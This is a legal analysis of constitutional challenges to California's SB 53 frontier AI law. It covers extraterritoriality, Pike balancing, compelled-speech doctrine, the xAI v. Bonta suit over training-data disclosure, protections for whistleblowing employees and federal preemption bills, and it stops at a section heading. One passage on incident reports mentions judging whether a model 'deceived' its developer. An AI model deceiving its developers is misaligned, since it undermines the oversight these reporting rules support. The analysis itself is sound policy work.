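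The second test concerns extraterritoriality, a state's attempt to control commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders.

The third test, *Pike* balancing, is named after *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which Arizona had ordered a grower to pack his cantaloupes in the state, although he could pack them more efficiently in California. Under this test, a court strikes down even a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits.

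The Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) narrowed the extraterritoriality test and left some confusion about *Pike* balancing. The case concerned Proposition 12, a California ballot measure that bans the sale of pork from pigs bred in tight confinement. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farms elsewhere. The producers argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce in other states. All nine justices rejected that rule, according to NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that many state laws, perhaps most, change behavior elsewhere, and gave income taxes and libel laws as examples. He read the older cases the producers relied on as being about protectionism, since the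 states in them had used price rules to take away outsiders' competitive advantages.

States still face some territorial limits on what they can regulate. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for a startup lobby group, notes the Supreme Court's suggestion that a state may violate the Constitution's structure if it regulates conduct elsewhere that does no harm within the state. The memo also cites a 2025 Eighth Circuit decision that struck down a Minnesota law controlling drug prices in sales outside the state.

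On *Pike* balancing, the justices divided into four groups:

| Justices | Could a court weigh these burdens and benefits? | Had the producers alleged a substantial burden? | Result they favored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let the *Pike* claim continue |

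Six justices thus preserved *Pike* balancing and five thought the alleged burden substantial, yet the producers lost. How lower courts should apply this split is unclear. In a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina says there is an argument that lower courts must follow the four justices who saw no substantial burden, even though five disagreed. Those four thought a law does not substantially burden commerce merely by disrupting a company's preferred way of doing business.

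### A model built once for the whole country

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that one state's AI rule becomes the rule for the whole country because of how companies build AI. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, but a developer usually trains one model for everyone, and it cannot write a safety assessment covering only one state's share of the risk. If it releases the model's weights openly, it cannot keep the model out of any state. A disclosure law would also make a company in Seattle or Austin publish information about decisions its staff made there.

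SB 53's wording helps this argument. Proposition 12 applied to sales in California, so a farmer could avoid it by leaving the California market. SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a large enough model, and its text does not require the training, the release or any customer to be in California. Mezzina distinguishes a ban on selling certain pork in California from a ban on raising pigs cruelly in Iowa if the pork later reaches California. He thinks the second would raise serious questions even after *Ross*, and SB 53, read literally, is closer to that. Arnold & Porter also counts laws that a company cannot escape by leaving the state among the best candidates for a *Pike* challenge.

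Courts could read SB 53 less literally. Allon Kedem, another lawyer on the a16z panel, notes that state courts may interpret a generally worded law as covering only activity connected to the state, to avoid a constitutional problem. That reading would exempt a developer with no operations or users in California, but it is hard to name a frontier developer in that position. The large Californian labs would be objecting to regulation of their activity within the state.

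More basically, SB 53 does not regulate the model. A developer can sell the same system in all fifty states and put one set of documents on its website, so it does not need different versions for different states. William Jay, the panel's third member, raised a concern about laws that bar a developer from marketing a model anywhere until it has filed disclosures with one state. SB 53 comes close to doing this, because a large developer that launches nationally without a transparency report risks a penalty. But the developer publishes the report on its own website, and no California official has to approve it before the launch.

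Ninth Circuit precedent supports both sides. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the court struck down the part of a California law that required sellers to pay artists a royalty on out-of-state art sales whose only link to California was the seller's residence. This is probably the best precedent for a developer challenging SB 53. In *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025), however, the court upheld California rules that restrict the state's card room owners from investing in out-of-state casinos. SB 53 also has a stronger local justification than the royalty law, because a dangerous model built in Texas could harm Californians in a way that an art sale in New York could not.

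Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, has looked for a stronger basis for challenging state AI laws than *Ross* leaves. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) bases a ban on extraterritorial laws on several constitutional clauses, not only the Commerce Clause. Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes a separate rule against state laws that structurally obstruct national commerce instead of merely burdening it. Its main precedent is *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), in which Washington State refused to let a man run a passenger service between Seattle and Portland because the route already had enough service. SB 53 would fit this theory poorly, since it gives California no power to refuse anyone permission to release a model.

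### The cost of fifty regimes

The patchwork argument is that even modest laws become a serious burden when every state has one. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) counted more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states by March 2026, already more than in all of 2025. The requirements can also grow from state to state. The law firm Akerman described an Illinois bill, SB 315, that would add yearly independent audits to duties like those in California and New York.

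Most bills never become law, though. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that as of June 2026 the most demanding state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had passed.

It is also unclear whether a court may count the effects of other states' laws as part of SB 53's burden on interstate commerce. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court told judges to consider what would happen if many states adopted similar laws. But in *Ross*, the Court read *Healy* as a case about protectionism, which weakens that passage.

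A patchwork argument is much stronger when two states' rules conflict. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required curved mudflaps on trucks while Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck could not lawfully drive through both states without changing its mudflaps. Frontier AI laws have mostly added duties without contradicting each other. New York's RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident and SB 53 ordinarily gives it 15 days, so a company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. An Illinois audit requirement would add work but would not prevent a developer from complying with SB 53.

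There is no known published estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer. The only state figure Perault and Ramaswamy give is a legislative fiscal summary's estimate that AB 1018 could cost local government agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That estimate does not cover AI developers. They also cite a study that found Europe's privacy law cut profits by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. The study supports their general point that complex rules favor incumbents, but SB 53 mostly spares small companies. The companies with the heavier duties also have substantial revenue, which weakens the objection that a developer with a free product cannot pass on its costs.

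In the pork case, the producers alleged in their complaint that Proposition 12 would raise farm production costs by 9.2%, or between $290 million and $348 million across the industry. The courts took these figures as true for the purposes of the ruling. As a rough comparison, a developer that spends $500 million a year would have to spend $46 million on compliance to match that percentage. This seems far too high for SB 53. According to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock 2025), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, the law by most accounts asks for safety protocols that every frontier developer already writes and publishes.

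Ramaswamy and Perault concede that judges almost never have good data on the costs and benefits of state laws, and that *Pike* offers no method for comparing them. They want legislatures to publish cost estimates with each bill and federal agencies to collect compliance data. Until then, the lack of evidence hurts the challenger more than the state, because the challenger must show that the burden is clearly excessive.

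### Whether the benefits are local

Perault and Ramaswamy doubt that laws of this kind make residents safer. They argue that a malicious developer could complete every required procedure and still release something harmful, and that a small company might neglect ordinary safety problems while it documents catastrophic ones. A challenger could add that most of any benefit goes to people outside California, where roughly eight in nine Americans live, and that only local benefits count under *Pike*.

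Bullock replies that whether such a law works is a policy judgment, and that federal judges are unlikely to substitute theirs for a legislature's. He also points out that the Court in *Pike* distinguished Arizona's packing order from safety laws, where it had long accepted local regulation. He calls the commerce argument against the best-known state AI laws "legally dubious". (A month earlier, in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, he had called it "legally meritless".)

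The objection that SB 53 also benefits people outside California is weak. A benefit to Californians is still local if people in Nevada share it, and an engineered pathogen or a large cyberattack would also harm California, where many of the labs are.

Judges sometimes disbelieve a state's safety claims. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot double trailers, which neighboring states allowed, after the evidence showed that they were about as safe as the shorter trucks Iowa permitted. A challenger to SB 53 would surely cite the attack on Hugging Face, which the state said did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That is a fair criticism, but a law that rarely requires an incident report is also easy to obey, so the same evidence reduces both the benefit and the burden that a court would weigh.

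### The framework, the reports and the ban on retaliation

The published framework is the part of SB 53 most vulnerable to this challenge, because a large developer can owe a penalty for breaking its own framework wherever the breach occurs. Suppose a company based in Seattle promises certain controls on its model weights and then fails to apply them at a data center in Iowa. California could seek a penalty for conduct in two other states. It would answer that the company made the promise publicly, including to users in California, and that a thief could use the weights against people there. Arnold & Porter accept that significant effects inside a state may justify a law that reaches outside it, but they think it is too early to say how courts will treat such cases.

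Company reports to OES raise the same problem on a smaller scale. State data breach laws generally apply when a breach affects the state's own residents, but SB 53 does not require a critical safety incident to have any effect in California. A developer could plausibly object to reporting an accident at a foreign laboratory that harmed nobody in the state. If Californians use the model, the state has an obvious interest and the developer only has to file a short report. The confidential summaries of risks from internal use are similar, and much of the work that Californian labs describe in them takes place in the state.

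The ban on retaliation is much harder to challenge because it regulates employment rather than a product. A developer cannot easily train a separate model for California, but it can apply California's rules to its California staff and other rules to its Texas staff. Employers already do this with wages and noncompete agreements. The ban also benefits California directly, since the people it protects work there. Arnold & Porter warns that having employees in a state may not entitle that state to regulate a company's AI work elsewhere, but banning retaliation against those employees does not do so.

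In *Bernstein v. Virgin America* (2021), the Ninth Circuit rejected an airline's argument that the dormant Commerce Clause barred California from applying its labor rules to flight attendants who spent only about a third of their working time in the state. California's argument is stronger for a safety researcher who works every day in a San Francisco office, because that researcher has a far closer connection to the state.

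### An employee in Texas or London

A harder case involves a safety researcher who lives and works in Austin for a developer headquartered in San Francisco. The researcher calls the California Attorney General's hotline about a dangerous model, and the company fires the researcher a month later.

Section 1107 does not say where a covered employee must live or work. But California courts presume that a state law does not govern conduct outside the state unless the Legislature made clear that it does. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that the state's overtime law covered full days worked in California by instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona. But the court refused to let them use the state's unfair competition law to recover overtime for work in other states, even though Oracle had decided at its California headquarters how to classify its instructors.

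The Austin researcher would try to distinguish *Sullivan* based on where the company broke the law. Oracle's violation was failing to pay for particular work, and its decision about classification was not unlawful by itself. Under section 1107.1, retaliation itself is the violation, so if executives in San Francisco ordered the firing, the unlawful act arguably took place in California. *Diamond Multimedia v. Superior Court* (1999) supports this approach, because the same court let investors outside California sue over alleged stock manipulation in the state.

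The company would answer that a firing happens where the employee works. It could cite *Ward v. United Airlines* (2020), in which the California Supreme Court held that whether a rule on pay statements applies usually depends on where the employee mainly works. It could also cite *Campbell v. Arco Marine* (1996), in which a state appeals court refused to apply California's employment discrimination law to a Washington State resident who alleged harassment outside California, even though her employer was headquartered in California.

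No known court decision addresses this question under SB 53. The outcome would probably depend on who made the decision and where, so internal emails and the reporting line would be important evidence. If a manager in Austin acted alone, the claim would probably fail. A clause in the employment contract choosing another state's law could also weaken the claim, because California restricts such clauses only for employees who mainly live and work in California.

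The researcher has a stronger claim against a gag rule, because a company-wide rule written in San Francisco would arguably violate SB 53 there, before anyone enforced it in Texas.

The presumption also makes the retaliation ban easier to defend under the Constitution. If judges apply the ban only when the employee works in California or the company retaliates from there, California is not controlling conduct wholly outside its borders. If they applied it to an Austin manager's decision about an Austin employee, the company would have a serious extraterritoriality argument, and under *Sam Francis* its San Francisco headquarters might not defeat that argument.

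A researcher in London would face the same presumption and some further obstacles. If the employer were a British subsidiary, the researcher might have to show that the Californian parent was responsible, because SB 53 counts affiliates' revenues when it defines a large developer but prohibits retaliation by the developer itself. A California court's order to stop the dismissal would be difficult to enforce in England. Courts also examine state burdens on foreign commerce more strictly than burdens on interstate commerce.

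The Attorney General can still investigate the developer based on a call from Austin or London, because SB 53 does not limit where a warning may come from. But the caller cannot know in advance whether they would have a claim if the company retaliates.

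## Whether SB 53's reports are unconstitutional compelled speech

A developer has a better argument against SB 53 under the First Amendment than under the Commerce Clause, because the state usually has to justify a law that compels speech, while a company bringing a Commerce Clause challenge has to show that the law's burden is clearly excessive. Freedom of speech includes a right to stay silent, which the Supreme Court has extended to corporations and to facts as well as opinions. The executive order raises the same objection when it directs the Commerce Department to list state laws that compel disclosure.

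The strength of the compelled-speech argument depends on which part of SB 53 is challenged: the required public statements about risk, the confidential reports to OES, the notice of employees' rights, or the bans on retaliation and gag rules.

### How courts judge compelled disclosure

| Test | What the state must show | When courts apply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The default for rules that dictate what someone says |
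| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary | Commercial speech |
| *Zauderer* review | The rule is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | Compelled commercial statements that are factual and uncontroversial |

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) write in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, while most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer* review. The outcome therefore often depends on whether a judge classifies the required statement as commercial speech. The core of that category is speech that only proposes a sale, such as an advertisement, but judges disagree about what else it includes.

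*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. Ohio required such advertisements to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement because an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding facts that would keep customers from being misled.

The Court was much stricter in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had ordered licensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court found *Zauderer* inapplicable because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinic's own, and because abortion is controversial. It also rejected a rule requiring unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no license, since California hadn't shown that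 the rule addressed a real problem and the statement had to appear in advertisements in as many as 13 languages. But the Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

Since *NIFLA*, companies have argued that scientific disagreement also makes a disclosure controversial. The Ninth Circuit allowed Berkeley to require a notice about cell phone radiation in 2019, but in 2023 it rejected a California cancer warning for glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Researchers also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. But SB 53 lets a developer report that it tested a model and found little danger, while the glyphosate rule required businesses to repeat a contested conclusion they rejected.

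Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 are less favorable to California. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required large social media companies to report whether and how their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked this requirement because it forced companies to describe their policies in the state's terms and so reveal their views on controversial political topics. The court suggested that a state could still require a company to disclose its existing policies.

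*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a children's online safety law that required businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children and to give the state confidential copies on demand. The court again applied strict scrutiny, reasoning that the law made companies give opinions on what material was harmful and "deputized" them as censors. A developer challenging SB 53 would most want to use this precedent because it concerned confidential reports about risk.

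### The climate disclosure cases

California's climate disclosure laws are closer to SB 53 in subject, since they don't concern the moderation of other people's speech. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. Business groups challenged both laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*, and in August 2025 the federal district court for the Central District of California refused to block either.

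In the latest confirmed ruling, in November 2025, the Ninth Circuit suspended the climate risk reporting law, SB 261, during the appeal but left the emissions reporting law, SB 253, in force. It heard argument on the appeal in January 2026. The judges gave no reasons for the November order. They may have been more troubled by a compelled prediction about risk than by a compelled measurement. If so, SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk are more vulnerable than its incident reports. But timing may also explain the order, because the climate risk reports were due within weeks and the first emissions reports were not due until later in 2026. The order is therefore weak evidence of how the court would treat SB 53.

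### xAI's suit over training data

The most important pending case for SB 53 is *xAI v. Bonta*, a challenge to another California law, AB 2013. Since January 1, 2026, AB 2013 has required companies that offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries. xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025.

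According to the law firm Goodwin, the company argued that AB 2013 compels speech, takes trade secrets without compensation in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and is unconstitutionally vague because nobody can tell how detailed a high-level summary must be.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasoning on speech and vagueness at length. Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to influence the views of xAI's models, and it quoted a passage about biased data. Bernal found that the passage came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute regulated what a model may say.

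He then chose intermediate scrutiny over the less strict *Zauderer* test. He was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he noted that the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" under intermediate scrutiny once there was evidence on how useful the summaries are and whether the law requires too much, but this fell short of the likelihood of success needed for an injunction.

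xAI's vagueness and takings claims did worse. Bernal answered the vagueness claim by pointing to the statute's list of topics and noting that xAI's own complaint used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout without difficulty. The takings claim failed at this stage because xAI had not described its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

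xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. It argues that commercial speech covers only proposals to make a sale, that the company has no economic reason to publish the summaries, and that AB 2013 resembles the law in *X Corp.* It set out the broader theory in a brief to the Supreme Court in a related case, xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). There it maintained that courts should relax their scrutiny only when a state restricts commercial speech or corrects a misleading advertisement, and never when it makes a silent company speak. Otherwise, it warned, a state could force Hermès to explain how it chooses who may buy a Birkin bag.

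In its July 15 brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California replied that information to help consumers choose a model is "classic commercial speech". The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and civil society groups supported the state, comparing the summaries to ingredient labels and pointing out that food companies have no economic reason to advertise saturated fat either. They also cited the Berkeley cell phone case, in which the Ninth Circuit held that *Zauderer* reaches beyond preventing deception. That precedent is a serious problem for xAI before a Ninth Circuit panel and for Bernal's choice of test, though it would not bind the Supreme Court.

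The Knight First Amendment Institute, which ordinarily defends speakers against the government, also sided with California. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it urged a relaxed standard for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. The advocacy group CAIDP wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that it expected a ruling before the end of the year. No decision is known as of early December 2026, and AB 2013 remains in effect.

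### What a ruling would mean for SB 53

xAI could win narrowly. If evidence showed that training-data summaries do little for consumers, a court could strike down AB 2013 without casting much doubt on SB 53, which serves public safety and would need its own evidence. A win on vagueness or trade secrets would also probably stop at AB 2013. But if the Ninth Circuit accepted that commercial speech includes only proposals to make a sale, nearly everything SB 53 makes companies publish would face strict scrutiny. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that supporters of AB 2013 consider such a ruling unlikely but fear its effect on SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

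A broad ruling for California on AB 2013 would help some of SB 53's disclosure requirements more than others. It would protect the transparency report that accompanies a new model, because customers can use it to compare products. That reasoning does not easily extend to the confidential summary of how a company uses an unreleased model internally, because customers never see it. If the court upheld AB 2013 under intermediate scrutiny, developers could still demand evidence that each of SB 53's disclosures works.

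xAI has also made an argument that California could turn to its advantage. Bernal relied partly on a decision about reports to a state agency, and xAI objects that such reports differ from statements to the public. If the Ninth Circuit agrees, that would give California a reason to defend SB 53's reports to OES separately even after losing on publication.

The Supreme Court could change the rules before or after the Ninth Circuit decides. The drug industry has asked it to review that earlier decision, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. On June 22 the justices invited the federal government's views, which they do for about a dozen of the thousands of petitions they receive each term (Morgan 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*). The petition was still pending in September. The administration dislikes state AI disclosure laws, but its agencies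 depend on compulsory reports about taxes, securities and medical devices, so it has good reason not to ask for strict scrutiny of every reporting requirement.

### Public statements about risk

SB 53's public documents contain both facts and judgments. Even a skeptical judge would probably treat the product information in a transparency report as commercial speech. The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and the framework's thresholds for dangerous capabilities depend much more on the developer's judgment.

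A challenger would compare these judgments to the reports in *NetChoice*, and the comparison is somewhat persuasive. The state defined the category of "catastrophic risk," and it is politically contested. It includes a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, which the model does through words. SB 53 could therefore look like another law that makes companies report on dangerous speech.

California can point out that SB 53 defines the harm as mass casualties or enormous property damage, not exposure to bad ideas, and that it excludes information already publicly available in similar form from other sources. The company sets its own thresholds and reports the assessments it made under its own framework. It does not have to declare its product dangerous, whereas the companies in *X Corp.* had to take positions on what counts as racism or extremism. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators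 to ask for facts instead of judgments and to tie disclosures to products. The transparency report fits that advice well, but the framework is somewhat more open to challenge because it also covers internal use and models that nobody can buy.

Courts will most likely apply intermediate scrutiny, and the requirement to publish documents should survive it. Preventing mass casualties is plainly a substantial interest, and developers can redact sensitive material. Even xAI conceded in its Supreme Court brief that health and safety warnings may have a special status. xAI also published its own frontier AI framework on December 30, 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013. Voluntary publication makes it harder for a company to argue that similar disclosures are unduly burdensome, though it does not waive the company's right to silence.

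SB 53's penalty for breaking a published framework mainly regulates what a company does. The Supreme Court held in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) that a newspaper could be liable for breaking a promise of confidentiality to a source, because it had chosen to make the promise. A developer would point out that SB 53 compels it to make a promise, but the company still decides what to promise.

SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk restricts speech instead of compelling it. The state can prohibit deceptive marketing, but the ban is not limited to marketing, so it could reach an executive's newspaper essay about AI policy. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and no majority accepted that false statements are always unprotected. The ban applies only to material statements and exempts reasonable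 ones made in good faith, which reduces the constitutional problem. A court could address the remaining problem by refusing to apply the ban to political debate.

### Confidential reports to the state

California will probably argue that a confidential report to OES deserves less scrutiny than a public statement. Its best support is *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law requiring drug companies to report large price increases to a state agency. The reports covered costs, profits and the factors behind each increase, and the agency published most of what it received. Judge Koh, writing for the majority, treated the law as a regulation of commercial speech and found that it passes intermediate scrutiny. Judge Bea accepted some of the basic price and sales disclosures but would have applied strict scrutiny to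 those about pricing strategy.

Koh called Oregon's approach to compulsory reports to a government sounder than the drug industry's. Oregon would apply strict scrutiny only if a report makes the company state a political or ideological view, while the industry would apply it to any report that doesn't qualify as commercial speech. Koh cited an Eighth Circuit decision on tax forms about cash payments and a D.C. Circuit decision on investment managers' reports to securities regulators. She also relied on *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule making fundraisers tell donors what share of past donations had reached charities, but suggested that the state could collect the same information and publish it itself.

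This reasoning fits SB 53 well, since a report to OES does not make a company deliver a message to its customers or interrupt anything it wants to tell them. But Koh did not adopt Oregon's approach as a holding, because the law survived under either approach. A later panel can follow her view but is not bound by it.

*NetChoice* shows that confidentiality alone will not make the reports constitutional. Under the industry's approach, it can even weaken California's defense. Courts give commercial speech less protection largely because consumers benefit from information, and consumers don't see a confidential report. A company could therefore argue that the report to OES deserves more scrutiny than the same facts printed on a label. Koh found such results counterintuitive and warned that the industry's approach would also endanger the requirement that charities file annual tax returns, which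 describe no commercial product.

A report's content is a better guide than its audience to whether requiring it is constitutional. A critical safety incident report states the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It resembles the reports that medical device makers send to the Food and Drug Administration when a device injures someone, or that carriers file after an accident. Deciding whether a model "deceived" its developer takes some judgment, but the judgment is a technical one about an event. If courts follow Koh's preferred approach, incident reports are probably the safest of SB 53's company disclosures from a First Amendment challenge.

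The summaries of risk from internal use are harder to defend. They contain forecasts, they concern systems that may never go on sale, and only the state sees them. If a court insisted on a commercial connection, it could apply strict scrutiny. California could then cite its compelling interest in preventing mass deaths and argue that confidentiality makes the rule narrowly tailored. But it would have to explain why SB 53 requires summaries only from large developers, when a smaller company's model might be just as dangerous. Under intermediate scrutiny, leaving out smaller companies would matter little, since Koh noted that states may generally address a problem piecemeal.

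Trade secrets support a separate claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's secret data could be property, but that publishing it was a taking only if the company had reasonably expected secrecy. The company had that expectation when the statute explicitly promised confidentiality, but not when it openly allowed disclosure. Developers have a much weaker claim against SB 53 than against AB 2013. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from public documents and keeps the secrets out of the state's own public reports. A claim would become plausible if officials released a secret they had received in confidence, but even then the usual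 remedy would be payment for that secret, not the end of the reporting rule.

### The notice of employees' rights

The notice to covered employees is literally compelled speech, since the employer must deliver a message that it might prefer its staff not to hear. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. NLRB* (2013), the D.C. Circuit considered a similar objection and struck down a federal rule requiring employers to post notices about union rights. The court relied on a labor statute that protects employers' speech, which it read in light of First Amendment cases.

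That decision only weakly supports a challenge to SB 53. The labor statute limits a federal agency and has no equivalent here, and the D.C. Circuit broadened its reading of *Zauderer* a year later. The Ninth Circuit has also allowed San Francisco to require landlords to give tenants contact details for tenants' rights groups before negotiating a buyout. An employer's notice is similar because it gives one party to an economic relationship accurate information about that party's legal position.

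The notice is also factual. It describes employees' rights under state law without making the developer agree that its models are dangerous, and the developer can add its own opinion. A developer could not plausibly call the existence of the Attorney General's hotline controversial in the way abortion was in *NIFLA*. The company must also describe its own investigation in updates to an anonymous reporter and briefings to directors, but these concern how it handled a complaint, and a court would probably regard them as ordinary workplace regulation.

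### Retaliation and gag rules

The ban on retaliation does not require a developer to say anything. It regulates the company's actions by forbidding it to fire, demote or otherwise punish an employee for a protected report. Firing someone may express disapproval, but that does not make it protected speech. If it did, laws against racial discrimination would be unconstitutional too.

A developer might claim that SB 53's ban on gag rules regulates speech, because contracts and company policies consist of words. The Supreme Court addressed this kind of argument in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), which upheld a law that pressed universities to give military recruiters equal access to their campuses. The Court explained that a ban on hiring discrimination regulates conduct even though it may force an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". A clause forbidding employees to contact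 the Attorney General is like that sign, because its purpose is to control what employees do.

SB 53's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers increases the amount of speech. The First Amendment restrains governments, so it does not generally protect researchers at a private company from being fired for criticizing their employer. SB 53 provides some of that protection, but only for disclosures about certain subjects to certain recipients. Protecting this speech does not censor the company, which can still tell the Attorney General and the public that the employee is wrong.

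A developer's remaining argument would be freedom of association. In *Slattery v. Hochul* (2023), the Second Circuit let an anti-abortion pregnancy center pursue its claim that New York could not make it employ people who had had abortions, because their presence might undermine its message. An AI company with a strong public position on safety could try to make a similar argument. It would have to show that employing someone who told the state about a danger prevents it from expressing its views, which is much harder for a business that sells software than for a group organized around a moral cause.

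A company's speech defense would be stronger if the alleged retaliation consisted only of words. If a company told reporters that a whistleblower had misunderstood the evidence, the employee might call this retaliation, but the company would be giving its opinion in a public dispute. A court would have to read SB 53 narrowly enough to allow such statements. The company would have a much weaker defense if it threatened to fire the employee or knowingly lied about the employee's record.

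## How Congress has tried to override state AI laws

Congress could displace SB 53's company duties even if every constitutional challenge to the law failed. Frontier AI clearly falls within Congress's power over interstate commerce, and valid federal statutes prevail over state law. If Congress passed such a statute, a developer would only have to show that its text covers the California rule, not that the rule imposes an excessive burden or violates the developer's speech rights. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. The argument in the headline is strong against an executive order but does not apply to Congress.

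Congress can preempt state AI laws only through a provision that imposes duties on private parties or gives them rights. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorizing sports betting, because it gave orders to state legislatures instead of regulating private parties. The Court said that the federal ban on state regulation of airline fares is valid because it gives airlines a right to set their own prices. Courts would probably treat a ban on state AI laws the same way, as giving developers a right to work free of state rules. That argument is easier to make when Congress also enacts federal rules for developers to follow.

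When a federal statute has an express preemption clause, courts look to its plain words without presuming that Congress meant to spare state law, as the Supreme Court held in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016). Two bills presented as creating "one national standard" can therefore have very different effects on SB 53, depending on their exact wording.

### New laws, old laws, floors and ceilings

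A federal law that only stopped states from passing new AI laws would leave SB 53 in force, since California enacted it in 2025. But the state could no longer strengthen it, for example by requiring the reports on incidents during training that OpenAI asked for in August 2026. If Congress instead banned states from enforcing their AI laws, SB 53 would remain law and the Legislature could still amend it, but the Attorney General could not sue a developer who violated it.

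The other distinction is between floor and ceiling preemption. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and lets stricter state laws stand. For example, the federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, but California employers must pay more than twice that. Ceiling preemption bars states from requiring more than the federal standard, even if a company could easily comply with both. Under the federal medical device statute, for instance, states may not impose safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A moratorium is harsher than either because it can suspend state law without setting any federal standard.

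| Proposal | State rules it would displace | Duration | What developers would owe instead | Fate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Almost any law regulating AI | 10 years | Nothing | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Senate funding version, June 2025 | The same laws, in states that took new broadband money | 10 years, briefly cut to 5 | Nothing | Ended with the same vote |
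| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development | 3 years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits | Sponsors moved on to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | No end date in the sponsors' summary | Similar duties, plus emergency federal orders | In committee when last confirmed |
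| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | No stronger state laws | Not applicable to stronger laws | Outside evaluations; government can block dangerous models | Summary published November 19 |
| MONITOR Act, late 2026 | No stronger state laws | Not applicable to stronger laws | Federal approval before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act, late 2026 | No stronger state laws | Not applicable to stronger laws | Government testing, binding standards, liability | Discussion draft |

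### The ten-year moratorium

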